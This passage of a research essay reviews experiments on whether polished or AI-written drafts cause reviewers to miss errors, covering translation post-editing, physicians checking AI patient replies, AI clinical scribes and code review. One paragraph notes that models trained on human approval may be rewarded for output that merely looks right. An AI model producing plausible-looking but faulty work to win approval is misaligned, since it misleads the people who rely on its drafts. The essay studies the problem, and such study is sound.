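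Meyer and colleagues also asked the Moses question to 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston. In the normal font, 69 per cent missed the error and answered "two", compared with 66 per cent in the hard font. If the groups were about equal in size, the true reduction is unlikely to be more than about 11 percentage points, far less than the 35 points in Song and Schwarz's first experiment. But nobody had warned these people about faulty questions, so a hard font might still help people who are already looking for errors, as reviewers usually are.

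Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) also found no benefit from hard-to-read fonts in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*. These studies weaken the case that easy reading hides errors, but they didn't test polish itself. A grey font makes letters harder to see, whereas an AI edit mainly changes grammar, wording and layout.

### How spelling and print affect marks

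Experiments on marking are closer to document review, because researchers can change an essay's spelling without changing its argument. In one, 51 trainee teachers marked English essays by second-language students, which researchers had edited to contain either one or seven spelling errors per 100 words. The trainees rightly gave the badly spelled essays lower marks for spelling, but they also gave them lower marks for vocabulary and for how well they supported their arguments. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one quality affects people's judgement of another.

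The effect doesn't always appear. In another experiment, 480 teachers marked an essay that came in 16 versions. The versions had between zero and 18 spelling errors and were either typed or handwritten with varying neatness. The marks did not differ significantly between versions.

A halo effect could make a well-spelled draft seem better argued than it is. But a lower mark for a badly spelled essay doesn't mean that the marker found more flaws in its argument, because the marker may have marked the argument down because of the spelling.

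Readers can also be stricter with work that looks finished. For *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) had eight markers, nearly all teachers, score 60 school essays in four versions. Two markers scored each version, and no marker saw the same essay twice. The table gives the average of the two markers' combined marks.

| Version | Ideas (out of 12) | Language (out of 8) | Total (out of 20) |
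|---|---|---|---|
| Original handwriting | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed, same errors | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Typed in a handwriting-style font, same errors | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |

The typed essays scored about 1.3 points lower than the handwritten ones, although the words and errors were the same. Correcting the spelling closed a little under two-thirds of the gap. In an earlier study by Russell and Tao, markers said errors were easier to overlook in handwriting. They also expected typed essays to be final versions, so they took the errors as a sign of careless proofreading. Some felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see, and were more forgiving.

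So a finished look doesn't always make readers less careful. These markers expected more of typed essays and penalized the errors they could see. An AI-polished draft would have few such errors, and the experiment can't show whether the markers would then examine the argument more or less closely.

### Factual errors in fluent answers

Wu and Aji (2023) compared how people react to factual errors and language errors in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in several ways. Some answers contained invented names, wrong numbers or bad advice, while others contained spelling or grammar mistakes. The researchers then checked the answers and edited them where necessary.

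The judges were 377 crowd workers and 20 "experts", who had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but were not specialists in the topics. They saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers turned their choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organisations use to rank players:

expected score of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

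The expected score is A's share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The table gives the ratings for answers of about 100 words.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling errors only | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammar errors only | 1015 | 1108 |

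Wu and Aji conclude that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers with grammar errors. The crowd workers' ratings barely support this, because an answer with several major factual errors has an expected score of only 51 per cent against one with grammar errors. The experts' ratings contradict it, giving the answer with grammar errors an expected score of 78 per cent against the one with factual errors.

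The experiment shows more clearly that crowd workers hardly penalised factual errors. In their ratings, a correct answer has an expected score of only 59 per cent against one with several major factual errors, compared with 83 per cent in the experts' ratings. The experts' ratings are less precise because they made only 200 comparisons. No answer contained both bad grammar and factual errors, so the experiment can't show whether bad grammar makes people more alert to false facts.

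Longer answers also got higher ratings. Crowd workers rated a correct answer of about 50 words at 970, lower than the 100-word answer with several major errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who took detail and the number of references as signs of quality, even when the references were of doubtful value.

Confident wording may hide errors too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), researchers instructed AI models to write more or less assertively and compared crowd workers' error reports with their own. The workers generally reported fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. Complex wording had a weaker effect. But the models wrote a new answer for each style, so the errors in the assertive answers may also have been harder to find.

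Some readers miss false statements because they don't know the facts. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate how factual short academic summaries were. When the summaries carried no label, people gave fluent fabrications an average of 6.28 out of 10 and true summaries 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written". But the fabrications included an invented Chinese dynasty and an invented molecule, and the researchers had excluded experts on the topics. Many participants probably couldn't have caught these errors even in clumsy prose, and the study didn't include a clumsy version for comparison.

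Experts may also change less in a text that reads well. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that academic authors' edits were about 63 characters smaller on average for AI-written abstracts than for human-written ones. The difference came mainly from features of the text, such as readability, and not from their beliefs about AI. When they didn't know who had written the text, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI abstracts. But the abstracts contained no planted errors, and the AI versions may have needed less work.

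### Atlassian's experiment

The workplace software company Atlassian published a more direct test in August 2026. Its researchers asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to IT support. The proposal had two planted flaws. It would create a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it, and it would measure success by website visits instead of the number of support requests.

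The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions: unpolished, AI-polished, or AI-polished with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

Reviewers who saw the polished version without the label were 22 per cent less likely than reviewers of the unpolished version to flag the missing plan, and 15 per cent less likely to flag the wrong measure. They were also 18 per cent less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finished.

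Atlassian doesn't report what share of reviewers flagged each flaw, so a relative fall of 22 per cent could mean a drop from 60 to 47 per cent or from 10 to 8 per cent. The company does say that polish made reviewers "significantly less likely" to spot flaws. With about 300 people per version, a 22 per cent fall would be statistically significant only if at least roughly 33 per cent of reviewers had flagged the flaw in the unpolished version. For a 15 per cent fall, the minimum is roughly 53 per cent. So either most reviewers flagged the second flaw without polish, or the evidence for that flaw is weaker than Atlassian's wording suggests.

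The reading times don't fit the idea that polish hides errors by making text easier to read. Reviewers spent 62 per cent more time on the polished version and read it 31 per cent more slowly. Atlassian's definition of polish includes replacing plain words with business language, which may have made the proposal harder to follow. According to Song and Schwarz's theory, harder text should have helped reviewers notice the flaws.

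The same figures suggest that the polished version was longer. If "31 per cent slower" means fewer words per minute, then

length of polished version ÷ length of unpolished version = 1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12

so the polished version was about 12 per cent longer. If it means 31 per cent more time per word, the polished version was about 24 per cent longer (1.62 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 1.24). Reviewers may therefore have missed the flaws partly because they had more to read. The added words could also have disguised a flaw, as when a vague sentence about "driving engagement" passes for a plan to attract users.

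AI editing can change a text's content in other ways too. Leibo, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that language models significantly altered the meaning of essays even when told to correct only the grammar. A cleaner test of polish would have a person correct the spelling and layout of a flawed draft without changing any claims.

Some of Atlassian's reviewers may have noticed the flaws but kept quiet. The 22 and 15 per cent falls in flagging are similar to the 18 per cent fall in willingness to give feedback. Someone who thinks a colleague has worked hard on a nearly finished proposal may not want to raise a basic objection. Atlassian had no version without the flaws, so it couldn't count false alarms, which it needed to do to separate reviewers' ability to spot flaws from their willingness to report them. It also used an AI to code the written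 answers. If reviewers phrased their criticism of the polished draft more gently, the AI may have missed more of it.

Atlassian says the "early draft" label and the request for feedback almost entirely removed the effect. The share of people who considered the polished draft highly finished fell from 37 to 21 per cent, close to the roughly 15 per cent implied for the unpolished version. Willingness to criticise returned to the same level as for the unpolished version. Atlassian does not separately report how many of these reviewers flagged each flaw. If they flagged as many flaws as reviewers of the unpolished version, extra length alone can't explain the original drop in flagged flaws, because the polished text was just as long with the label as without it.

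This fits the idea that reviewers take polish as a sign of finished work, since the label changed how finished the draft seemed. But the request for feedback may have mattered more than the label. Braz and Aeberhard's code reviewers found far more security flaws when simply told to focus on security. Atlassian didn't test the label and the request separately. It also didn't add them to the unpolished version, so the two might improve reviews of unpolished drafts as well.

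Atlassian also reports that experience protects reviewers. Polish sharply reduced flagging among entry-level employees and people under 30, but made no meaningful difference among managers or people aged 46 and over. Managers tend to be older, so these last two groups may be largely the same people. Each group is only part of the sample, which makes a real effect easier to miss, and Atlassian gives no figures for either. Its description of them as "largely immune" is stronger than the published evidence supports.

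*The great AI witch hunt* describes a survey of 17 experienced academics who review for leading conferences on human-computer interaction. AI editing made the passages they read more readable, but their judgements remained consistent. This is weak evidence that polish does not affect error detection, because a survey this small could easily have missed a modest effect, and it did not measure how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

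If managers really did better in Atlassian's experiment, they may have done so because they had read many such proposals and knew to ask how employees would hear about a new website. That knowledge would help them review other business plans, but not necessarily a polished document on an unfamiliar subject.

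## Fluent and rough machine translations in the hands of editors

Translation allows a natural comparison between rough and polished drafts, because machine translation changed from clumsy to fluent from about 2016 while the editor's job stayed the same. That job, called post-editing, is to check a machine translation against the original text and correct the mistakes. If polish hides errors, editors should have started to miss a larger share of them.

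The older, statistical systems chose likely translations for short phrases and joined them, often with garbled grammar. In 2016, Google launched a neural system, which used a single network trained on translated texts and produced much smoother sentences.

Researchers judge translations on fluency, which is how well the text reads, and accuracy, which is how faithfully it conveys the original. (Processing fluency is a different concept, meaning how easy reading feels.) A French leaflet might say "Les patients n'ont pas besoin de jeûner avant l'examen", meaning that patients don't need to fast before the test. A rough translation might be "The patients not have need of to fast before the examination", which is awkward but accurate. A fluent but inaccurate one might be "Patients need to fast before the test". Nothing in that sentence looks wrong, so an editor will find the error only by checking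 the French.

### Students and two generations of software

*The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (Yamada, 2019) repeated a 2014 experiment with Google's newer translation software. In both experiments, Japanese students of English corrected Google's translation of the same 486-word passage about Steve Jobs. The students were taking a practical translation course but were not training as translators.

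| | Statistical system (2014) | Neural system (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the machine translation | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |
| Effort, compared with translating from scratch | 75% | 79% |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural translation, although they found the work about equally hard. But the comparison is between two experiments, three years apart, with students from different universities, and Yamada reports that the difference in correction rates was not statistically significant.

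The rate could have fallen even if the students were just as alert, because the neural system made different errors. In an invented example, students correct 90 per cent of easy errors and 55 per cent of hard ones. They would correct 78 per cent of the errors in an old translation with 20 easy errors and 11 hard ones, but only 69 per cent in a new translation with four easy errors and six hard ones. Better software can therefore lower the correction rate just by removing easy errors.

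Something like this seems to have happened. Two sentences accounted for 52 per cent of the errors that students left in the neural translation, and the same two had caused the most trouble in 2014. In one, Apple's chief executive Gil Amelio "turned to" the company NeXT, but in the translation he moved there. In the other, Jobs was "credited" as a producer of *Toy Story*, but in the translation he became a member. Students edited that sentence more than average, so apparently many noticed a problem but couldn't fix it. Yamada attributes both failures mainly to limited English, which would make them gaps in knowledge rather than errors missed because of expectations.

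### Professionals and the early neural systems

Professional translators also found neural errors harder to spot. In *A Comparative Quality Evaluation of PBSMT and NMT using Professional Translators*, Castilho, Moorkens and colleagues (2017) gave them 1,000 sentences from online courses, translated from English by a statistical and a neural system. The translators saw the two systems' output mixed together. They corrected each sentence, rated it from 1 to 4 for fluency and accuracy, and marked its errors. Two translators worked on German and three on each of the other languages.

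| Language | Fluency: statistical / neural | Accuracy: statistical / neural | Mistranslations and omissions: statistical / neural | Seconds per segment: statistical / neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.60 / 2.95 | 2.85 / 2.79 | 527 / 407 | 75 / 73 |
| Greek | 2.86 / 3.08 | 3.44 / 3.46 | 507 / 540 | 78 / 70 |
| Portuguese | 3.15 / 3.22 | 3.73 / 3.79 | 401 / 400 | 58 / 55 |
| Russian | 2.70 / 3.08 | 2.98 / 3.12 | 579 / 567 | 105 / 106 |

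The neural translations were more fluent in every language, but accuracy hardly changed. Errors in word order and word endings became less common, while only German had clearly fewer mistranslations and omissions. In one example, an English speaker asked what happens if a medical student "wants to opt out of doing abortions". The neural system produced a fluent Greek sentence about a student who wants to opt to do them.

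The translators changed fewer of the sentences produced by neural machine translation and made fewer keystrokes, but saved little time. They may have spent the time looking for errors instead of typing, which would fit their comment that the errors were harder to identify. Castilho and colleagues did not plant errors or count how many the translators missed, so the study can't show whether the detection rate fell.

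In a pilot study, *What Do Post-Editors Correct?* (Álvarez-Vidal, Oliver and Badia, 2021), four professional translators made fewer corrections to a neural translation of a medical text than to a statistical one. This study has the same limitation, in that the translators may have made fewer corrections because there were fewer errors or because they missed more.

In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, Fischer and Läubli (2020) tested whether professionals treat machine translations differently from human ones. Ten in-house translators at an insurance company checked German documents translated into English, French or Italian. Half the segments came from professional translators and half from a neural system trained on the company's own texts. The researchers told the translators that every segment was machine-translated, so that they would judge them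 all by the same standard. The deception seems to have worked, as one translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a segment that a person had translated.

The editors flagged omissions in 19 of the 631 human-translated segments and 18 of the 636 machine-translated ones. They flagged wrong terms somewhat more often in the machine segments, but the difference was not statistically significant for any type of error. They edited more of the machine segments than the human ones in English and French, and slightly fewer in Italian.

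This suggests that a good machine translation can look much like a professional's work to an expert. It doesn't show that experts catch errors equally well in both kinds of translation, because nobody knows how many errors each contained. If the machine translation had twice as many omissions and the experts caught half as large a share of them, the counts would be the same.

### Translations by large language models

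The most direct test of fluency compares two translations by the same language model. For *BlAInded by Fluency* (2026), Scourneau and De Faria Pires had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial about the European Union into French twice. One prompt only asked for a translation. The other also asked for varied vocabulary and natural French that didn't copy English sentence structures. The researchers randomly gave each of 12 master's students in translation one of the two versions to correct. Two experienced translators had already marked the errors in both versions. The table averages the two translators' assessments of the students' work.

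| | Plainer translation | More idiomatic translation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 31 | 24 |
| Left untouched | 49% | 71% |
| Corrected successfully | 31% | 15% |
| Errors left untouched, per student | 15 | 17 |

The students left a much larger share of errors untouched in the more idiomatic version. Only six students worked on each version, so the result is not very precise, but a rank test on the published figures gives p = 0.04.

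In one sentence of the original, a war had "horrified European populations". In the idiomatic French version, it had deeply shocked public opinion. "European" was missing, and three of the six students did not restore it. The plainer version had kept the word. The two groups were therefore looking for different errors, and those in the idiomatic version may have been harder, as with Yamada's neural translation. The annotators sometimes considered the idiomatic version's errors more serious.

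Students may have trusted the smoother text too much, as Scourneau and De Faria Pires suggest. But the idiomatic version was also harder to check because it rearranged the sentences. When a translation follows the English word order, an editor can compare the two texts phrase by phrase, and a missing word leaves an obvious gap. Students in an earlier study often didn't check the translation against the original at all. Unless the researchers made them read the original first, they mostly edited the translation as if it were an ordinary text.

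None of these studies planted the same errors in a smooth and a clumsy version with the same sentence structure, which would be a cleaner experiment.

### What professionals miss

Professional translators also leave serious errors in fluent machine translations. In *Smarter edits?*, Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) asked eight of them to correct Dutch translations of English news and biomedical texts. A small language model had translated the texts, and the researchers had planted two critical errors in each 200-word text. These were changes to negation, serious mistranslations and serious omissions. Without any help, the translators fixed 20 out of 32 errors (62.5 per cent).

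The translators could probably have corrected most of the remaining errors if they had noticed them. In other texts, software highlighted suspicious words, and the researchers highlighted by hand any planted errors it had missed. The same translators fixed about 90 per cent of the planted errors in those texts. The highlights showed where to look but didn't supply the right translation, so the translators must have known enough to correct most of these errors.

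Professionals did worse in *QE4PE* (2025), where Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in Italian and Dutch translations by an ordinary neural system. The six translators who worked without highlights changed only 44 per cent of them. In one medical abstract, "No significant differences were found" had become "significant differences were found". Three of the six corrected it, compared with only seven of the 18 who worked with highlights.

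The six editors did best on two errors in the altered version. All of them changed an added piece of text, and five changed a literal translation of the video game title *The Last of Us*. Only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers, and none corrected either of two wrong acronyms in another passage. An editor can often see that a literal title is wrong without looking at the original, but swapped numbers still read well. The pattern is loose, with only one or two examples of each kind of error, but it is what one would expect if editors rely heavily on how the translation reads.

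Both experiments show that professionals miss serious errors in fluent text. Neither included a rough translation for comparison, so they don't show whether professionals would miss fewer in clumsy text. Having so much grammar to repair in a clumsy draft might even distract them.

Knowledge of the subject may also help editors. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) compared 16 researchers in language technology with a group of four translators, linguists and students. Both groups corrected French machine translations of abstracts from the researchers' field. Their versions differed significantly, particularly in fluency and the accuracy of technical terms, and Minder and colleagues stress that knowing the field is important. But four people are too few to represent translators, and Minder and colleagues encouraged the researchers to edit their own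 abstracts. Those who did knew what each sentence was meant to say, which may have helped as much as their general expertise.

### A smaller share caught, but not always a worse text

Editors who catch a smaller share of errors can still produce a better translation if the draft had far fewer errors. Yamada's students left 3.2 major errors in the neural translation, compared with 6.9 in the statistical one.

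GPT-5's two translations differed less in their number of errors, and students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the idiomatic version, so they left about as many in it as in the plainer one. They missed about 21 of the 31 errors in the plainer version and 20 of the 24 in the idiomatic one. They also introduced new errors while editing, about six per text in the plainer version and two in the idiomatic one. The finished texts therefore had about 27 errors when students started from the plainer version and 22 when they started from the idiomatic one.

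These totals count a clumsy phrase the same as a reversed meaning. A translation with fewer errors could still be worse if those left are more serious or harder for the final reader to notice. A reader may ask what a garbled instruction means, but a patient who is clearly but wrongly told to fast before a test will probably do it.

Overall quality scores can hide such errors too. In van Tellingen and colleagues' experiment, translators left more than a third of the critical errors uncorrected when they worked without highlights, compared with about a tenth when they had them. Yet an experienced translator rated the finished texts about equally good in both cases.

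## Whether AI drafts hide errors better than human drafts

Experts miss serious errors in fluent AI text, but they might miss just as many in a person's draft. A fair comparison is hard because an AI draft differs from a rough human one in at least four ways. Its prose is usually more polished. Reviewers may know that an AI wrote it, which could make them more trusting or more suspicious. It may contain different kinds of errors, some harder to spot. And it may contain more or fewer errors, which matters partly because reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

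Most studies change only one of these things, or change several at once. Atlassian's experiment mainly varied polish, and reviewers flagged fewer flaws in the polished proposal. GPT-5's two French translations differed in polish and in the number and kind of errors.

Organisations would benefit from knowing which difference is responsible, because they can label AI drafts or ask for plainer writing but can't easily change the kinds of mistakes a model makes.

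Researchers could test whether errors are harder to find in AI drafts by planting the same errors in an AI draft and a human draft of the same document, then giving both to experts without saying who wrote them. Any difference in the detection rate would come from the writing. To measure the effect of knowing the author, they could give the same drafts to other experts and say which one the AI wrote.

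### The same false stories in different words

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, used a fairly similar design, but with news stories and ordinary readers. They had ChatGPT produce new versions of human-written false stories in several ways. Ten crowd workers then judged whether each story was factual, based only on their impression while reading.

| Version | Number of stories | False stories recognised as false |
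|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 100 | 40.7% |
| Paraphrased by ChatGPT | 50 | 38.4% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT to be more convincing | 50 | 24.2% |
| Expanded by ChatGPT from one sentence | 50 | 21.4% |

AI paraphrasing made little difference to how well readers spotted false claims, and four of the ten readers did slightly better on the paraphrased stories than on the human ones. But nine of the ten did worse on the stories that ChatGPT had been told to rewrite to be more convincing.

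Those instructions asked for a "serious, calm and informative" style, which is close to what many people want when they ask an AI to make a draft sound professional. ChatGPT also had to keep the content the same, so the kind of error stayed roughly constant. The result therefore gives some support to the idea that polish hides errors.

However, the readers saw different stories in each style, because Chen and Shu drew separate samples to avoid repetition. Chance differences between the samples could easily explain the two-point gap for paraphrased stories, but probably not the 16-point gap for the convincing ones.

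The readers also accepted most of the false stories written by people, so many readers probably didn't know the facts. An expert who does know them might not be swayed by a calm tone. The scores cover only false stories, so they can't show whether the serious style made readers worse at spotting false stories or just more willing to believe any story.

### Doctors who check AI replies to patients

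Experts can miss a large share of errors in AI drafts, even in their own field. Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One reply misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

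In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians. Only one physician corrected all four, so the other 19 each sent at least one error to a fictitious patient.

Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least 20 per cent must have edited the draft and still left the error in. So not all the misses came from physicians approving drafts unread.

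Primary care physicians learn to recognise blood clots and diabetic ketoacidosis, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain most of those misses. It could explain some of the misses on vaccination, because the official advice had changed.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. In the experiment, 22 per cent of the drafts contained errors. If errors are rarer in practice, physicians may miss an even larger share of them. But physicians may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world trials, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending.

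Ninety per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent considered the drafts safe to use. This fits automation bias, and the experiment shows that doctors can miss most of the errors in AI drafts. But every draft came from an AI, so the experiment didn't vary any of the four differences, and it doesn't show whether the physicians would have missed fewer errors in human drafts, such as a nurse's.

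### What AI leaves out of clinical notes

A draft can also be wrong because something is missing. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor then edits and approves it. The draft can leave out something important or include something invented, which researchers call a hallucination or confabulation.

Omissions were the more common problem in several studies. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed AI drafts from their own consultations. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited draft notes for patients leaving an emergency department in Seoul. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report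 Writing?* cites Grolleau and colleagues' study of clinical summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Study | AI drafts | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | 64 (18%) | 41 (12%) |
| Song and colleagues | 50 | 6 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
| Grolleau and colleagues | 100 | 25 (25%) | 2 (2%) |

Omissions, such as a requirement missing from a program, are also hard to catch. In *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out that the reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. A note that doesn't mention a patient's weight loss can read just as well as one about a patient who hasn't lost any weight.

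AI reviewers have this difficulty too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and commercial AI review tools. Together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the models and tools may have caught so many errors partly by flagging too much.

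The physicians who judged the drafts in Taylor and colleagues' study had also held the consultations. They probably noticed omissions that an outsider would have missed, but they couldn't have counted omissions of things they had forgotten themselves, so the true share of notes with omissions may be higher than 18 per cent.

Most of the errors were minor, but 5.3 per cent of the notes contained one that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. The software company recorded how much physicians changed a separate group of 960 notes, and they left 14.9 per cent unedited. This doesn't necessarily mean they were careless, because 68 per cent of the notes in the quality assessment had no problems.

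Doctors who edit AI notes change clinical content as well as language. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits by 73 clinicians. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or lab orders, 30 per cent involved symptoms and 27 per cent involved medicines, with some edits in more than one category. Only 7 per cent changed the tone or the degree of certainty. This is some evidence against the idea that polished drafts lead doctors to read only for style. But a draft that already reads well has little style to correct, and the study can't show how many factual errors the clinicians left in.

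### Whether doctors' own notes are any better

Doctors leave things out of their notes too, so frequent omissions in AI notes don't mean that AI notes hide errors better than human ones. O'Kane and colleagues report that in direct comparisons, AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to invent it or add irrelevant detail. Inventions therefore become more common when an AI writes the note, even though omissions still outnumber them.

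A doctor can at least see an invented statement on the page and question it, but the statement may look normal. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" when the record said "moderate". Both words make sense in that sentence, so only someone who knew the patient or checked the record would notice the error.

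Inventions are also more likely than omissions to be serious. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing inventions in 1.47 per cent of sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45 per cent of sentences in the consultation transcripts. About 44 per cent of the inventions and 17 per cent of the omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That works out at about six serious errors of each kind per 1,000 sentences, although the rate for inventions is based on sentences in the notes and the rate for omissions on sentences in the transcripts.

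Song and colleagues compared AI and human notes on the same patients. Six emergency physicians each wrote notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other physicians then rated the notes without knowing how each was written.

| Average rating (out of 5) | Physician's own note | AI draft | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
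| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The raters considered the AI drafts more complete and more correct than the physicians' own notes. Human editing made the drafts more concise but slightly lowered their ratings for completeness and correctness. But the raters agreed only weakly about correctness, and they saw each AI draft six times. When the researchers counted only the ratings from the first viewing, the notes no longer differed significantly in correctness.

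The audit found six omissions in the AI drafts. Song and colleagues looked for the same items in the physicians' own notes, and 21 of the 36 notes (58 per cent) also lacked them. They take this as a sign that the items weren't very important. But they looked only at items the AI had omitted, so the figure can't show whether AI or physicians omit more overall. They also didn't check whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, which would have directly tested whether reviewers catch omissions.

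The researchers did check what happened to the AI's one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is consistent with experience helping reviewers catch errors, but one error and one physician can't establish that. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same patient earlier, so they were more likely than usual to know there was no splint.

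Counting the natural errors that reviewers find can't show whether AI drafts hide errors better either. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. But if errors are harder to spot in AI summaries, those summaries could contain more errors that the raters missed.

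### Labelling the same code as human or AI

Researchers can isolate the effect of a provenance label by giving everyone the same work and changing only its stated author. Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, presented at the software engineering conference FSE. Participants reviewed a change to a program and decided whether to accept a suggested revision. The code was simple or complex, the suggestion was correct or wrong, and the label attributed the suggestion to a person or an AI.

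Participants accepted more of the wrong suggestions when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and the researchers found no evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

This experiment tests only the effect of the label, because participants saw the same code whether they believed an AI or a person had written it. It cannot show whether AI code is harder to check because of how it is written or the errors it contains.

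Labels could still make a difference despite the lack of a clear effect. An experiment with about 190 people per label can reliably detect a difference in acceptance only if it is at least about 14 percentage points. A label could also make some people more trusting and others more suspicious, with little effect on the average.

In a smaller experiment, people found and repaired errors more successfully when they knew that an AI had written the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and fix errors in three programs written with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. The researchers told half the participants where the code came from. This group also searched more and reported a higher mental workload. Most of the others didn't realise that an AI had written the code.

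The label may have helped by giving people a reason to look harder. But the informed group also used Copilot more often during the task, which may have helped them fix the code. Tang's participants also had 20 minutes to work on each program, whereas those in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to accept or reject a suggestion. People who become more suspicious may need time and tools to review better.

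Professional developers say they are stricter with AI-written code than with human-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about how they review proposed changes. About 65 per cent said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61 per cent that they required more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 44 per cent said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19 per cent for a human-written one.

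These answers describe what developers believe they do, and Rahman and colleagues call the experimental evidence on labels mixed. They cite an older study in which 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labeled as machine-written. Reviewers could also be stricter with AI code without being better at telling good changes from bad ones.

### Whether AI code is made to look right

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that AI code may be harder to check whether or not it is labelled as AI-written. Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as misreading a specification or being overconfident, and a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model builds code from the most probable next pieces, so Spinellis argues that its code looks plausible even when it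 is faulty.

He also points out that a programmer who works without AI has to understand unfamiliar code before changing it successfully. Someone who reviews an AI's change can approve it if it has passed its automatic checks, while mistakenly believing they understand the code. Spinellis thinks junior programmers are most at risk, because people with less skill are also worse at judging how much they know.

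The argument is reasonable, and developers also train many models on human approval, which can reward answers that merely look right. But probable code isn't always convincing. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 pieces of code by people and three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but more often contained parts that did nothing and leftovers from debugging. A reviewer can see such faults without working out the logic.

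Tang and colleagues describe AI code as stronger than human code in syntax but weaker in logic. Logic errors are harder to see than a missing bracket, but some of those in their experiment would still stand out. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, Copilot wrote valid code that gave a lion a feather colour.

If reviewers accept more bad suggestions when code is complex, AI code should be easier to review because it is simpler. But Cotroneo and colleagues also found more high-risk security flaws in AI code, and reviewers often miss such flaws unless somebody tells them to look. AI code may therefore make some errors easier to catch and others harder, and an overall detection rate would not show the difference.

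### What happened when a company doubled its output

If AI code hides bugs better than human code, more bugs might get past review at a company that relies on it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The average developer went from 21 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of them.

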